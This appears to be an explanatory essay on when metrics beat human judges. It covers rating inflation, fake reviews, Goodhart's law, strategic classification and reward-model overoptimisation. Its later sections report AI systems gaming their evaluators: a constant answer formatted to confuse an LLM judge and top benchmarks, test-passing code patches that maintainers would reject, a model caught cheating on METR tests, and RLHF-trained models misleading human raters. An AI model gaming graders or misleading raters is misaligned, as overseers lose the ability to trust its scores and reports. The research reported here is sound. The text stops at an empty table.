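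The study is also weaker evidence about self-interest than the Gujarat experiment. The term b could represent a taste for people who share the manager's hobbies, or an honest belief in a useless interview question. Hoffman and colleagues say only that managers were "biased or mistaken", and they had no systematic data on what managers stood to gain. Nobody changed the managers' pay to see whether their choices improved. They also warn that a manager's private impressions may be more useful in skilled jobs, where the work is more complex.

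### Why ratings drift upwards

On online labour platforms, an employer hires somebody for a remote task such as programming or graphic design, then rates the work from one to five stars. Employers aren't paid to rate generously, but a low rating can bring complaints from the worker. It can also keep the worker from getting future jobs, and many employers would feel guilty about that.

*Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) uses records from one large online marketplace, where the share of jobs with a perfect five-star rating rose from 33% in 2007 to 85% in 2016. Average ratings also rose at four other online marketplaces, including one for home rentals. Workers might have improved, so Filippas and colleagues needed a second measure of employer satisfaction.

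For ten months, the platform also asked employers for private feedback, which it promised not to show to workers or other employers. About 15% of employers said privately that they would probably or definitely not hire the worker again, while fewer than 4% publicly gave three stars or fewer. Of those who would definitely not rehire the worker, 28.4% still publicly gave at least four stars. Over the same months, private scores fell while public scores for the same jobs rose.

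Written comments showed a similar pattern over a longer period. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015. Filippas and colleagues trained a model on early reviews to predict stars from comments, then compared its predictions for later comments with the stars employers gave. They estimate that more than half of the rise in ratings over six years came from falling standards rather than better work.

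The platform then began showing future employers an average of each worker's private scores. It released the scores in batches, so workers could seldom tell who had given them a bad one. Private scores started to rise immediately, although the tone of the written comments changed little. Employers now had little reason to fear an angry worker, so Filippas and colleagues conclude that many were giving higher scores to avoid hurting the worker's chances of being hired. The platform made the change for everyone at once, so this was not a randomised experiment, but the work probably did not suddenly improve, since the tone of the comments stayed steady.

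Rising ratings also push later ratings higher. Once most workers have five stars, four stars looks like a warning, so an employer who would once have given four now gives five to avoid harming the worker. Collecting more ratings cannot fix this bias, because the employers share it.

### Reviews that sellers pay for

A shopper who writes a fake review has a simpler motive, which is payment from the seller. *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio) describes a market in which Amazon sellers recruit buyers through large private groups on Facebook and other sites. The researchers collected data from the groups by hand, then followed the products' ratings, prices and sales ranks on Amazon.

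Sellers bought reviews for many kinds of product, including some that already had high ratings and plenty of reviews. The products' average rating and number of reviews rose significantly, but only for a short time. The full study, *The Market for Fake Reviews*, reports a large causal effect on sales, which the researchers identified using a sharp but temporary change in Amazon's policy. Sellers therefore benefited even though the higher ratings did not last, much as a malware seller on GitHub needs only a few days of apparent popularity.

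Because sellers pay people to buy the product before reviewing it, these reviews can come with the proof of purchase that Meng and colleagues recommended. One researcher told Nautilus that sellers have to buy their reviews from a relatively small number of people, so the same reviewers turn up on the same products. Products with paid reviews can still be identified with high accuracy by looking for these clusters.

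### Raters who give the work to an AI model

Researchers and AI companies often get human ratings from crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for a fixed payment. Workers gain by finishing sooner or with less effort, and they can now use an AI model to produce a plausible answer. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers, 100 of whom had run crowd studies with written answers. Of these 100, 58 had used crowds to evaluate AI output, and 44 had noticed AI-written answers in their data.

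Researchers can't reliably judge how common AI-assisted submissions are from the ones they notice. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) measured this more directly in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They persuaded 408 people to share their chat histories and work records. All of them worked on Prolific, a platform for research participants, and used ChatGPT at least weekly. The records covered 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026.

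ChatGPT had contributed to only 1% of the submissions, with no detectable increase over the period. About 68% of the workers had used it at least once, but 5% of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The true rate of AI use may be higher, because the study could not detect the use of other AI services, which most of these workers also used. But people who use ChatGPT every week may rely on AI more than the average worker. The figures also cover all kinds of research tasks, and Sehgal and colleagues did not report a separate rate for people evaluating AI output.

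Prolific gave workers almost no financial reason to avoid using AI. Researchers approved payment for 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions, about the same as for the rest. Where study instructions clearly prohibited AI, they approved all 60 assisted submissions that had a payment decision. Prolific's optional AI detector checks only open-ended answers, but just over half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other short fixed answers.

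The share of survey participants who appear to use AI varies widely between platforms. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and on Amazon's Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2025, with about 50 people on each. They flagged participants who admitted using AI or whose copying and pasting suggested it, which was 8% on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. This method can flag innocent people and miss careful cheats, but these errors are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

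When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for another group on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5% still used AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy. Many of these workers apparently wanted to finish the survey however they could. Crowdworkers can also be careless without using AI. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compared how well people and models decide whether "they" refers to one person or several. It had to discard the answers of 23 of its 41 crowdworkers, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated coding tasks from 14 published papers with 165 crowdworkers, who agreed with other human coders less than language models did. Neither result shows how much of the problem was due to lack of effort rather than lack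 of skill.

If some raters pass their work to a model similar to the LLM judge being tested, the judge will seem to agree with people more than it does. This would hardly matter at Prolific's 1% rate, but a rate close to Mechanical Turk's would make the comparison worthless.

### The owner of a metric has interests too

When a formula replaces a judge who has a stake in the outcome, the formula's owner may have a stake too. In *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, their 1998 description of the Google prototype, Sergey Brin and Larry Page expected search engines funded by advertising to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". The top result for "cellular phone" on their own prototype was a study of how phoning distracts drivers. They doubted that a search engine paid to show phone advertisements could easily justify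 that result to its advertisers.

They also saw that a search engine's owner could add a little to the scores of friendly companies and take a little from their competitors, and that outsiders would struggle to detect it. The owner can also profit from leaving poor results alone, because a company that already appears at the top of the results for its own name has less need to buy an advertisement there. Brin and Page wanted a competitive search engine that was open to academic study, but Google began selling advertisements in 2000.

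Their warning was a prediction based on incentives, so it doesn't show how far any search engine has favoured its advertisers. To measure that, an experiment like the one in Gujarat would have to run the same ranking system under two different sources of income, which no outsider can arrange. An owner also has reasons to restrain itself, since users may leave if the results get bad enough. But an owner that adjusts a formula in its own favour changes every result at once, whereas a corrupt auditor affects only the plants he visits.

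The hiring study's data also came from an interested party, the company that sold the test. Its marketing promised lower staff turnover, which was the main outcome Hoffman and colleagues measured. Nothing suggests that this affected their findings, but an employer choosing a test would want results from someone who does not sell one.

### When a judge's interest is a reason to use a metric

A formula has a real advantage where nobody can remove the judge's interest, because it isn't influenced by hope of repeat business or pity for a worker. On the labour platform, hiding the raters' identities did not stop the inflation, because they were still reluctant to do harm. Such a platform might do better with a record of something employers do for their own benefit, such as rehiring a worker.

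But a formula removes personal interest only from the step it performs. A star average is already a metric, and computing it correctly doesn't remove the bias from ratings that people gave out of kindness or for payment. A computer that compared the Gujarat auditors' figures with the legal limits would have approved the same dirty plants. A sensor that sends readings straight to the regulator would remove the auditor, but the plant would then have a reason to tamper with the sensor.

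Corruption among judges is therefore a weaker argument for metrics than it seems. In Gujarat, most of the false reports disappeared once someone else paid the auditors and they faced a real chance of being caught. An institution that compares a new metric with badly paid or compromised judges may credit the metric with a gain that paying the judges differently could also have produced. The studies that Grove and colleagues reviewed are better evidence for metrics than cases of bribed reviewers, because most of the experts in those studies probably had nothing to gain from the verdict.

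## Why a score loses accuracy when people try to raise it

Gujarat's polluters and Amazon's sellers depended on people who would supply false inputs. A score can also lose accuracy when every input is true. A pupil who memorises past exam papers answers the questions correctly, but the mark is a poor guide to what else the pupil knows.

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Campbell's law, a related and arguably older idea, is that the pressure also corrupts whatever the indicator was supposed to monitor. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms that are usually grouped under Goodhart's name.

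### Four ways a measure fails

One reason, called "regressional", is that choosing the highest score partly selects for error in the measurement. If a shop tests twenty blenders and stocks the winner, that blender is probably good and is still the best bet, but it probably also had a lucky test, so it will tend to do a little worse in customers' kitchens. This happens with any inexact measure, even if nobody changes their behavior in response to it.

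A measure can also move outside the range where it worked (the "extremal" case). For example, wind gauges may read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for. The link between measured wind speed and damage on ordinary days will then no longer hold in the worst storms.

In the "causal" variety, someone changes something that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher who drills pupils in general test-taking skills, perhaps sincerely believing that it helps. Scores rise, but the pupils may have learned nothing else, and a pupil's result on one test becomes a worse guide to their result on another.

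The "adversarial" variety is deliberate gaming. According to a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. These mechanisms often occur together. For example, a seller who games a rating also makes it more likely that a shop picking the top-rated product will choose one whose rating overstates its quality.

### A model of gaming

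A small model shows how much gaming a metric can withstand before a human judge becomes the better choice. Write an item's score as:

score = quality + error + gaming

Suppose each extra point is worth an amount s to the item's maker, where s stands for the stakes. Raising the score by g points costs g² / (2a), so each further point costs more than the last, and a is the maker's ability to game. The maker keeps going until one more point would cost as much as it is worth, which happens when:

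g = a × s

*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) uses a model of this form, but without measurement error. If all makers are equally able to game the score, every score rises by the same amount, so the makers waste their money and the ranking doesn't change. Equal gaming still harms a decision-maker who uses a fixed pass mark, because more items clear it. It also does harm on a scale with a ceiling, such as five stars, because good and mediocre items end up together at the top.

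If ability varies, gaming moves some items up more than others and so acts as additional noise. When quality, error and gaming are unrelated to each other, and quality has a variance of 1, the squared correlation between score and quality is:

1 / (1 + error variance + gaming variance)

The squared correlation between a score and quality is the share of the variation in quality that the score can predict. For example, a metric might have an error variance of 0.5, and a human judge, who is less consistent, an error variance of 1. The judge's squared correlation is then 0.50. The metric's squared correlation depends on the stakes, as this table shows when gaming ability has a variance of 0.125.

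| Stakes | Gaming variance | Metric's squared correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.125 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.29 |

At stakes of 2, gaming has brought the metric down to the judge's level. In general, the metric is more accurate as long as:

gaming variance < judge's error variance − metric's error variance

Gaming variance grows with the square of the stakes, so doubling the stakes quadruples it. A trial in which nothing depends on the score tests only the conditions in the top row of the table. Most studies in Meehl's tradition were run under similar conditions.

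With more judges, it takes less gaming to make the metric less accurate than human judgement. If a judge's error is all noise, averaging two independent judges halves the error variance to 0.5. The pair is then as accurate as the metric when nobody games it, and more accurate when anybody does. An institution that can afford only one judge per item should therefore tolerate more gaming of its metric than one that can afford a panel.

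Gaming also lowers the expected quality of the items that people select for their high scores. If all the terms follow bell curves, an item that scores 3 points above average has an expected quality 2 points above average when nobody games, but only 1.5 points above average when gaming has a variance of 0.5.

### Where the break-even rule bends

The rule assumes that the ability to game a score is unrelated to quality. Frankel and Kartik doubt this, because the two could be positively or negatively related. Pupils who are well prepared for college often come from families that can also pay for test coaching, so quality and gaming ability may rise together. Online sellers who buy fake reviews may also sell lower-quality products, so there the relationship may be negative.

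With the error and gaming variances still at 0.5 each, if quality and gaming have a correlation of 0.5, the metric's squared correlation with quality is 0.68, slightly higher than with no gaming. If their correlation is −0.5, it falls to 0.32, far below the judge's 0.50. So a metric that works well for admissions could fail on a marketplace with the same average amount of gaming.

The rule also assumes that nobody games the judge, but people did game the auditors in Gujarat and the readers of fake Amazon reviews. If gaming adds a variance of 0.5 to the judge's verdicts too, the judge's squared correlation drops from 0.50 to 0.40, and it takes twice as much gaming of the metric to make it less accurate than the judge. A fair comparison therefore needs an estimate of how much people would game the judge if the judge's opinion carried the same stakes as the metric.

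### Muddled information

The economics paper *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) examines a score that reflects two traits that vary between people. One is their "natural action", meaning what they would do if nobody were watching, and the other is their ability to game the score. As the stakes rise, the score may still predict something well, but an observer learns more from it about who is good at gaming and less about natural actions, which are what the observer wanted to know.

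Frankel and Kartik also found that showing people's actions to more observers can leave the existing observers worse informed. For example, if landlords start checking the credit scores that banks use, borrowers have more reason to game their scores, and the banks may learn less from them. A metric can therefore lose accuracy even if its owner changes nothing.

Their later analysis of manipulable data concerns how heavily a decision should depend on a score. Suppose sites' quality and gaming ability are unrelated and each have a variance of 1, and a search engine sets a site's rank by multiplying its score by a weight. The best weight appears to be 1 in data gathered before any site gamed its score. Once sites respond to that weight by gaming their scores, the average squared error is 1.00, which is no better than treating every site as average.

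An engine that keeps re-estimating the weight as sites adapt will settle at about 0.68, which cuts the error to 0.32. The best weight is lower still, at about 0.59, with an error of 0.29. Lowering the weight slightly from 0.68 barely affects how well the engine uses its existing data, but it gives sites less reason to game, which improves the data. The lower weight is hard to maintain because, with less gaming, an estimate from fresh data would be about 0.74, and an engine that kept re-estimating would return to about 0.68. One bank among many has a further problem. Borrowers respond to the whole market, so a bank that underuses credit scores does little to reduce gaming and makes worse loans than its competitors.

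### When effort reveals or improves quality

A score can stay informative even when people work to raise it. In the kind of signalling that Michael Spence analysed in 1973, better candidates can raise their score more easily. A hard exam is an example, if able candidates need less study for each extra mark. They then study up to a level that weaker candidates would not find worth the effort to reach, so the ranking by marks can match the ranking by ability exactly. The employer still learns who is more able, even if the studying has no other benefit.

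Effort to raise a score can also improve the item being scored. A website owner who makes pages load faster to rank higher also helps visitors, so this is not gaming in the sense used here. Frankel and Kartik point out that a college may care about a student's ability to prepare for a test, because that ability helps in later courses. If the college cares about it enough, Frankel and Kartik's advice to put less weight on the score can reverse.

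The same pressure can help or harm, depending on the easiest way to gain a point. If learning the subject is easier than learning the examiner's habits, high stakes lead students to learn more of the subject. With keyword tags on web pages, adding popular search terms was much easier than improving the page, so pressure to rank higher made the tags less accurate.

### Strategic classification

Computer scientists treat the problem as a game between two players, called Jury and Contestant in *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015). Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and wants it to classify them correctly by their original data. Contestant reads the rule and changes his own data only if acceptance is worth more to him than the money or effort the change takes.

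Their opening example is school admissions. The number of books in a family's home correlates strongly with a child's success at school, but parents who learn that a school counts books can fill an attic with unread ones. Suppose a place is worth the price of 50 books to every family, and the school wants children from homes that started with more than 100. If it requires 100 books, any family with more than 50 will buy enough to get in. If it requires 150, only families that started with more than 100 will buy the rest. The school then admits exactly the children it wanted, though some of their parents have to buy books that nobody will read.

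The higher bar works because all families face the same prices and value the place equally. If some can borrow books from a friend, no single bar separates the two groups, and differences in gaming ability again act as noise. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method for setting the rule when, as with the books, the cost of a change depends on the difference between the costs of the new and old states. For costs in general, they proved that even coming close to the best rule is NP-hard, so computer scientists expect that no efficient method exists.

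They tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They estimated how much a spammer would lose by making each change. Removing a link to malware, for instance, defeats the purpose of the message. When they simulated even a small amount of gaming, their classifier was more accurate than a standard one, and this held when their estimates were substantially wrong.

*Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) reproduced their set-up and found that a standard classifier's accuracy fell from 81% on the original data to about 54% once people could game it, when guessing would have scored 50%. Training a classifier to anticipate the gaming brought accuracy back to about 80%. The people were simulated and always made the best available move, so the fall is probably steeper than a real one. The recovery also depends on knowing how much effort or money each change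 takes.

Many institutions keep their scoring rules secret to prevent gaming. Hardt and colleagues consider this a weak defence, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out by seeing who gets accepted.

### When a machine searches for high scores

A computer program can game a score further than a person would bother to, because it can generate thousands of answers for very little money and submit whichever one scores highest. AI developers do this on purpose with a "reward model", which is usually a language model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer people would prefer. Gehrmann (2025) argues in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that reward models do the same job as the metrics used to evaluate translations or summaries, although researchers in the two fields seldom cite each other. Research on reward models is therefore good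 evidence about what happens to a quality metric when a program optimizes heavily for it.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran the classic experiment at OpenAI with models of the GPT-3 generation, and reported it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so a large reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human raters, and its "gold" score counted as true quality. They had this model compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then used the comparisons to train smaller "proxy" models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

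They then raised the proxy score in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, the developer repeatedly adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

To compare different amounts of optimisation, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised model's answers have moved from those of the original model. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. They defined d as its square root and found that these formulas fitted the gold score:

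best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the original model. The term α is the rate at which optimisation improves the answers at first, and β determines how quickly further optimisation reduces that gain. The values of α and β differ between proxies and between the two methods.

In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks when d equals α / (2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.2, picking the best of 10 answers raises the gold score by 0.90 points, and picking the best of 100 raises it by 1.18. The gain peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers and falls to 1.16 by 60,000. With these numbers, most of the benefit comes early and the decline is slow, so a developer who stops somewhat late loses little. A larger β would make the decline much faster.

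Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it still fitted when they tested up to 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller values of β in both methods, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

They explained the results with Manheim and Garrabrant's categories. Choosing answers by their proxy score also selects for the proxy's errors. This makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it can't make the gold score fall if the errors are normally distributed. They therefore attributed most of the fall to extremal failure, in which the search reaches answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

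The gold model was a stand-in for people, so the experiment could not measure any gap between what raters choose and what they want. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that the formulas might fail for models that could. AI systems have since learned to game both automatic graders and human judges.

### The shape of the error

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that whether strong selection still helps can depend on the tail of the error, meaning how often very large errors occur. If the tail is light, like a bell curve's, huge errors are so rare that a very high score usually reflects both high quality and a favourable error. If the tail is heavy, a very high score is more likely to come from one enormous error.

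Two hypothetical graders mark answers whose true quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The noisy grader adds a random error to every mark, drawn from a bell curve with a variance of 0.5. The other grader marks 999 answers in 1,000 exactly right but gives the remaining one a random bonus of up to a million points because of some quirk in the answer. The table shows the average true quality of the answer each grader picks, in points above the average answer.

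| Answers to choose from | Noisy grader | Grader with a rare quirk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.26 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.05 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.65 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 3.14 | 0.00 |

The grader with the quirk is better until there are enough answers to choose from that one of them triggers the quirk. That answer then wins regardless of its quality. With 10,000 answers, choosing by score is worthless. A developer who checked 200 random answers by hand would have an 82% chance of seeing no fault in this grader. Good agreement with people on ordinary items is therefore weak evidence that a metric is safe to optimise.

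Kwa and colleagues proved two results about a score that is the sum of true quality and an independent error. If the error has a light enough tail, meaning that large errors are very rare, the expected quality of the selected answers rises without limit as the selection threshold rises, provided quality itself has no upper bound. If the error's tail is heavy enough compared with that of quality, expected quality falls back to the average for all answers before selection. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that when the error follows a power law with a heavier tail than quality has, higher scores go with lower quality among the top-scoring answers.

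Developers often try to limit the damage by penalising a model for moving far from its original answers. Kwa and colleagues showed that this may fail when scores are heavy-tailed. A model that gives a million-point answer once in every 10,000 attempts raises its average score by 100 but hardly differs from the original. Best-of-n cannot exploit such answers as easily because it finds them only by chance. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) concludes that best-of-n avoids the severe form of this failure for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores.

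The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined seemed to have light tails. The researchers used the reward model Starling 7B to score 16,000 answers from the language model Llama 7B-chat, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve. When they searched directly for text with extreme scores, they found only small gains. This was reassuring about two small models of the time, but the proof of safety also depends on errors being unrelated to quality, which they thought was probably untrue in practice.

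### Newer tests

Later research has made the point at which selection starts to hurt easier to predict. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) looks at problems whose answers are either right or wrong. Suppose right answers score higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out. More candidates help at first, until some wrong answer gets a freakishly high score. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, with means μ and standard deviations σ, the wrong answers catch up at roughly:

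n = exp((μ_right − μ_wrong)² / (2 × (σ_wrong − σ_right)²))

If the mean scores of right and wrong answers are 1 point apart, and the standard deviations are 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, the formula gives about 7 candidates. Reducing 1.5 to 1.25 raises the result to about 3,000. The formula is only a rough guide to the best number of candidates, but it shows how much that number can depend on the spread of the wrong answers' scores, which an average accuracy figure doesn't reveal.

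Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-and-proxy experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They wanted to know how far a developer can safely optimise with a given amount of preference data. In their theory, the largest achievable gain is approximately proportional to:

√(min(log M, K))

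M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and K is the KL divergence from the original model. Optimising further helps only until K reaches about log M, after which the developer needs more data for further gains. Because this limit is logarithmic, adding data raises it slowly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the best achievable gain by only about 40%.

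The best gold scores in their experiments followed this pattern closely. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy when the preference data were noisy, so the exact curve is uncertain. But the experiments clearly ruled out gains proportional to M, or even to its square root. The preferences again came from a model instead of people.

The rise and fall also appears when the score comes from a written checklist. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to answer medical questions, using a cheap LLM judge to mark each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, the cheap judge and a stronger one from another company both marked the model's answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then declined, while the cheap judge's score climbed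 to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

The stronger judge has faults too, but a fixed bias would shift all its scores by the same amount, so it could not make them fall while the other judge's scores rose. Yang and colleagues suspect that generic criteria such as "well-organized" contributed to the decline, because one template can satisfy them on every question. They trained against the cheaper judge, as most developers would, because the stronger one cost 20 times as much. A decline is not inevitable, though. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that it depends on whether the proxy's errors change the ranking.

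When the proxy does misrank answers, it can severely damage the model trained on it. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal questions lost 43 percentage points of accuracy while its answers grew longer and filled with citations and legal jargon. Errors too small to cause this can still slow training. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a middling score for a bad answer may keep a model producing similar answers for a long time, even if the best answer scores higher.

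An overall accuracy figure can hide these faults because it mostly reflects ordinary answers, while optimisation favours the top scorers. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes checking whether the answers with the highest proxy scores are also the best, and using the result to limit how many candidates a system chooses from. The check needs answers whose true quality is already known.

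## AI systems that game automatic graders and human judges

Unlike a seller gaming a rating, an AI model in training can game its grader without working out what raises its score. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common, including bad answers that score well because of a fault in the grader. Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI system gets a high score, in training or in a test, by a route its designers did not intend.

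*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) lists several early examples of gaming that were easy to spot. In one from 2016, a program learning to steer a boat in a video game circled, hitting the same target repeatedly for points. In another, from 2017, a model trained to raise its ROUGE score, which counts words shared with a reference summary, wrote summaries that people could barely read.

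A machine can also make far more attempts than a person, and its tricks are easier to reuse. Anyone can copy text that fools an LLM judge and paste it into thousands of answers, while a seller who wants another fake review has to find another reviewer.

### An empty answer at the top of the leaderboard

A company that releases a new language model wants a good score to advertise. It can get one from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on pairs of anonymous AI answers, but collecting enough votes can take weeks or months. Automatic benchmarks are quicker because an LLM judge grades the model's answers to a fixed set of questions, often by comparing them with another model's. Their rankings agreed closely with Chatbot Arena's.

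In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) entered a "null model" in three automatic benchmarks. The model was a few lines of code that gave the same answer to every question. They first tried simple persuasion, such as "Pick me!" or a claim to have met every grading criterion. The judge, a version of GPT-4, chose these answers less than 1% of the time.

They then exploited the fact that an LLM judge receives its instructions and the answers it must grade as one block of text, so a suitably formatted answer can make it mix up the two. The researchers wrote one such answer by hand and improved it with an automated search, though even the improved version answered none of the questions.

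| Benchmark | Best verified model | Constant answer, written by hand | Constant answer, after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate adjusted for length | 57.5% | 76.8% | 86.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 82.6% | 67.2% | 83.0% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 8.96 | 7.75 | 9.55 |

The final version scored well ahead on two benchmarks and level with the best model on the third. The researchers ran their search on a different, public set of questions and the result carried over to the benchmarks, so keeping the benchmark questions secret would not have prevented this.

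LLM judges tend to favour long answers, so AlpacaEval adjusts its win rates for length. This defence helped the constant answer, which was short, raising its win rate from 76.9% to 86.5%.

The judge dated from late 2023, and newer ones may resist this trick. The attack was also deliberate, so it doesn't show that a model would find the weakness in ordinary training. But the judge's good record of agreement with human voters did not reveal the weakness, because that record was based on real attempts to answer the questions. An organiser who read the entry would have seen the problem immediately, but Zheng and colleagues warn that a determined cheat could use a language model to write a less conspicuous one.

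### Code that passes its tests

A program can pass its tests and still be unfit to use. Tests do seem harder to fool than an LLM judge, because they run the program and check what it does. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, compared whether programs pass tests with whether they are fit to use. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source software projects. An AI system writes a patch for each problem, and automated tests check whether the patch works.

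METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts. The four reviewed 296 patches by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had accepted years before. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human patches, so METR reported every result as a share of 68%. A model whose patches they accepted 34% of the time would therefore score 50%. On this adjusted scale, the models' scores from maintainers were still 24 percentage points lower on average than their scores from the tests, compared with 35 points lower without the adjustment. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

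Some of the rejected patches were only badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project, or failed to solve the original problem despite passing the tests. GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models on code quality, a difference the tests could not detect. Valid solutions seemed to fail the tests only rarely. When maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 of the problems, they found only one problem for which a valid solution had failed.

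The adjustment assumes that maintainers wrongly reject a good AI patch as often as a good human one. That is reasonable, but some of the human patches may have looked dated. The review also differed from a normal one because the maintainers lacked their usual automated checks and the models had a single attempt, whereas human programmers normally revise a patch after comments. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults. It also found weak signs that maintainers' verdicts were improving more slowly than test scores, but these mostly disappeared when it counted only the models that were the best of their time.

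The study can't show whether the models were gaming the tests or had learned to make tests pass without learning to write code that a stranger can maintain. Either way, the score overstates how much of the work a buyer can use. But if the cause is gaming, more training against the same tests should widen the gap between the score and the usable work.

AI systems do cheat in the stricter sense. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR had an AI system read GPT-5's reasoning from METR's tests, and this review caught the model cheating many times. Checking only the final scores could have missed this.

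### Running out of tests

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. The estimate depends heavily on which tasks METR uses. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the horizon's estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 when METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026.

Long tasks are expensive to build, so there have never been many. *How to game the METR plot*, a blog post, pointed out that only 14 tasks fell in the range of one to four hours, where the leading models of 2025 were. METR had published the topic of each, so a developer could raise its result by training on similar material, perhaps without meaning to. A commenter replied that the general trend did not depend on those few tasks, because it covered six years and also appeared in other datasets. By 2026 the set had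 too few long tasks to measure the leading models well. Only five of its 228 tasks were at least 16 hours long, and METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

METR responded with longer tasks, including some that have no answer key. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results and reports that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. The models kept improving quickly at tasks whose answers software can check but did worse on tasks that called for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. METR asked models to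 design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

This difference is roughly what one would expect if models become good at whatever a machine can mark. Developers can run reinforcement learning cheaply on mathematics and code, where software checks each answer, but not on choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. The gains on checkable work are real but are a poor guide to performance on other work, and an organisation that wants to measure that other work needs people to mark it.

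### Training on approval

AI systems can game human judges too. Developers commonly train language models to score well on a reward model that predicts human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If raters sometimes approve wrong answers, the language model can learn to give the kinds of wrong answers they approve.

Wen and colleagues tested whether this happens. In one task, a model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. People judged the models' output from before and after training with a reward meant to imitate human approval.

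For the stories, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the story, but at several thousand words it was too long to read properly in that time. For the programs, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes each and could run the code on their own inputs. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task, and what the training rewarded | Wrong answers accepted, before training | After | All verdicts that were wrong, before training | After |
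|---|---|---|---|---|
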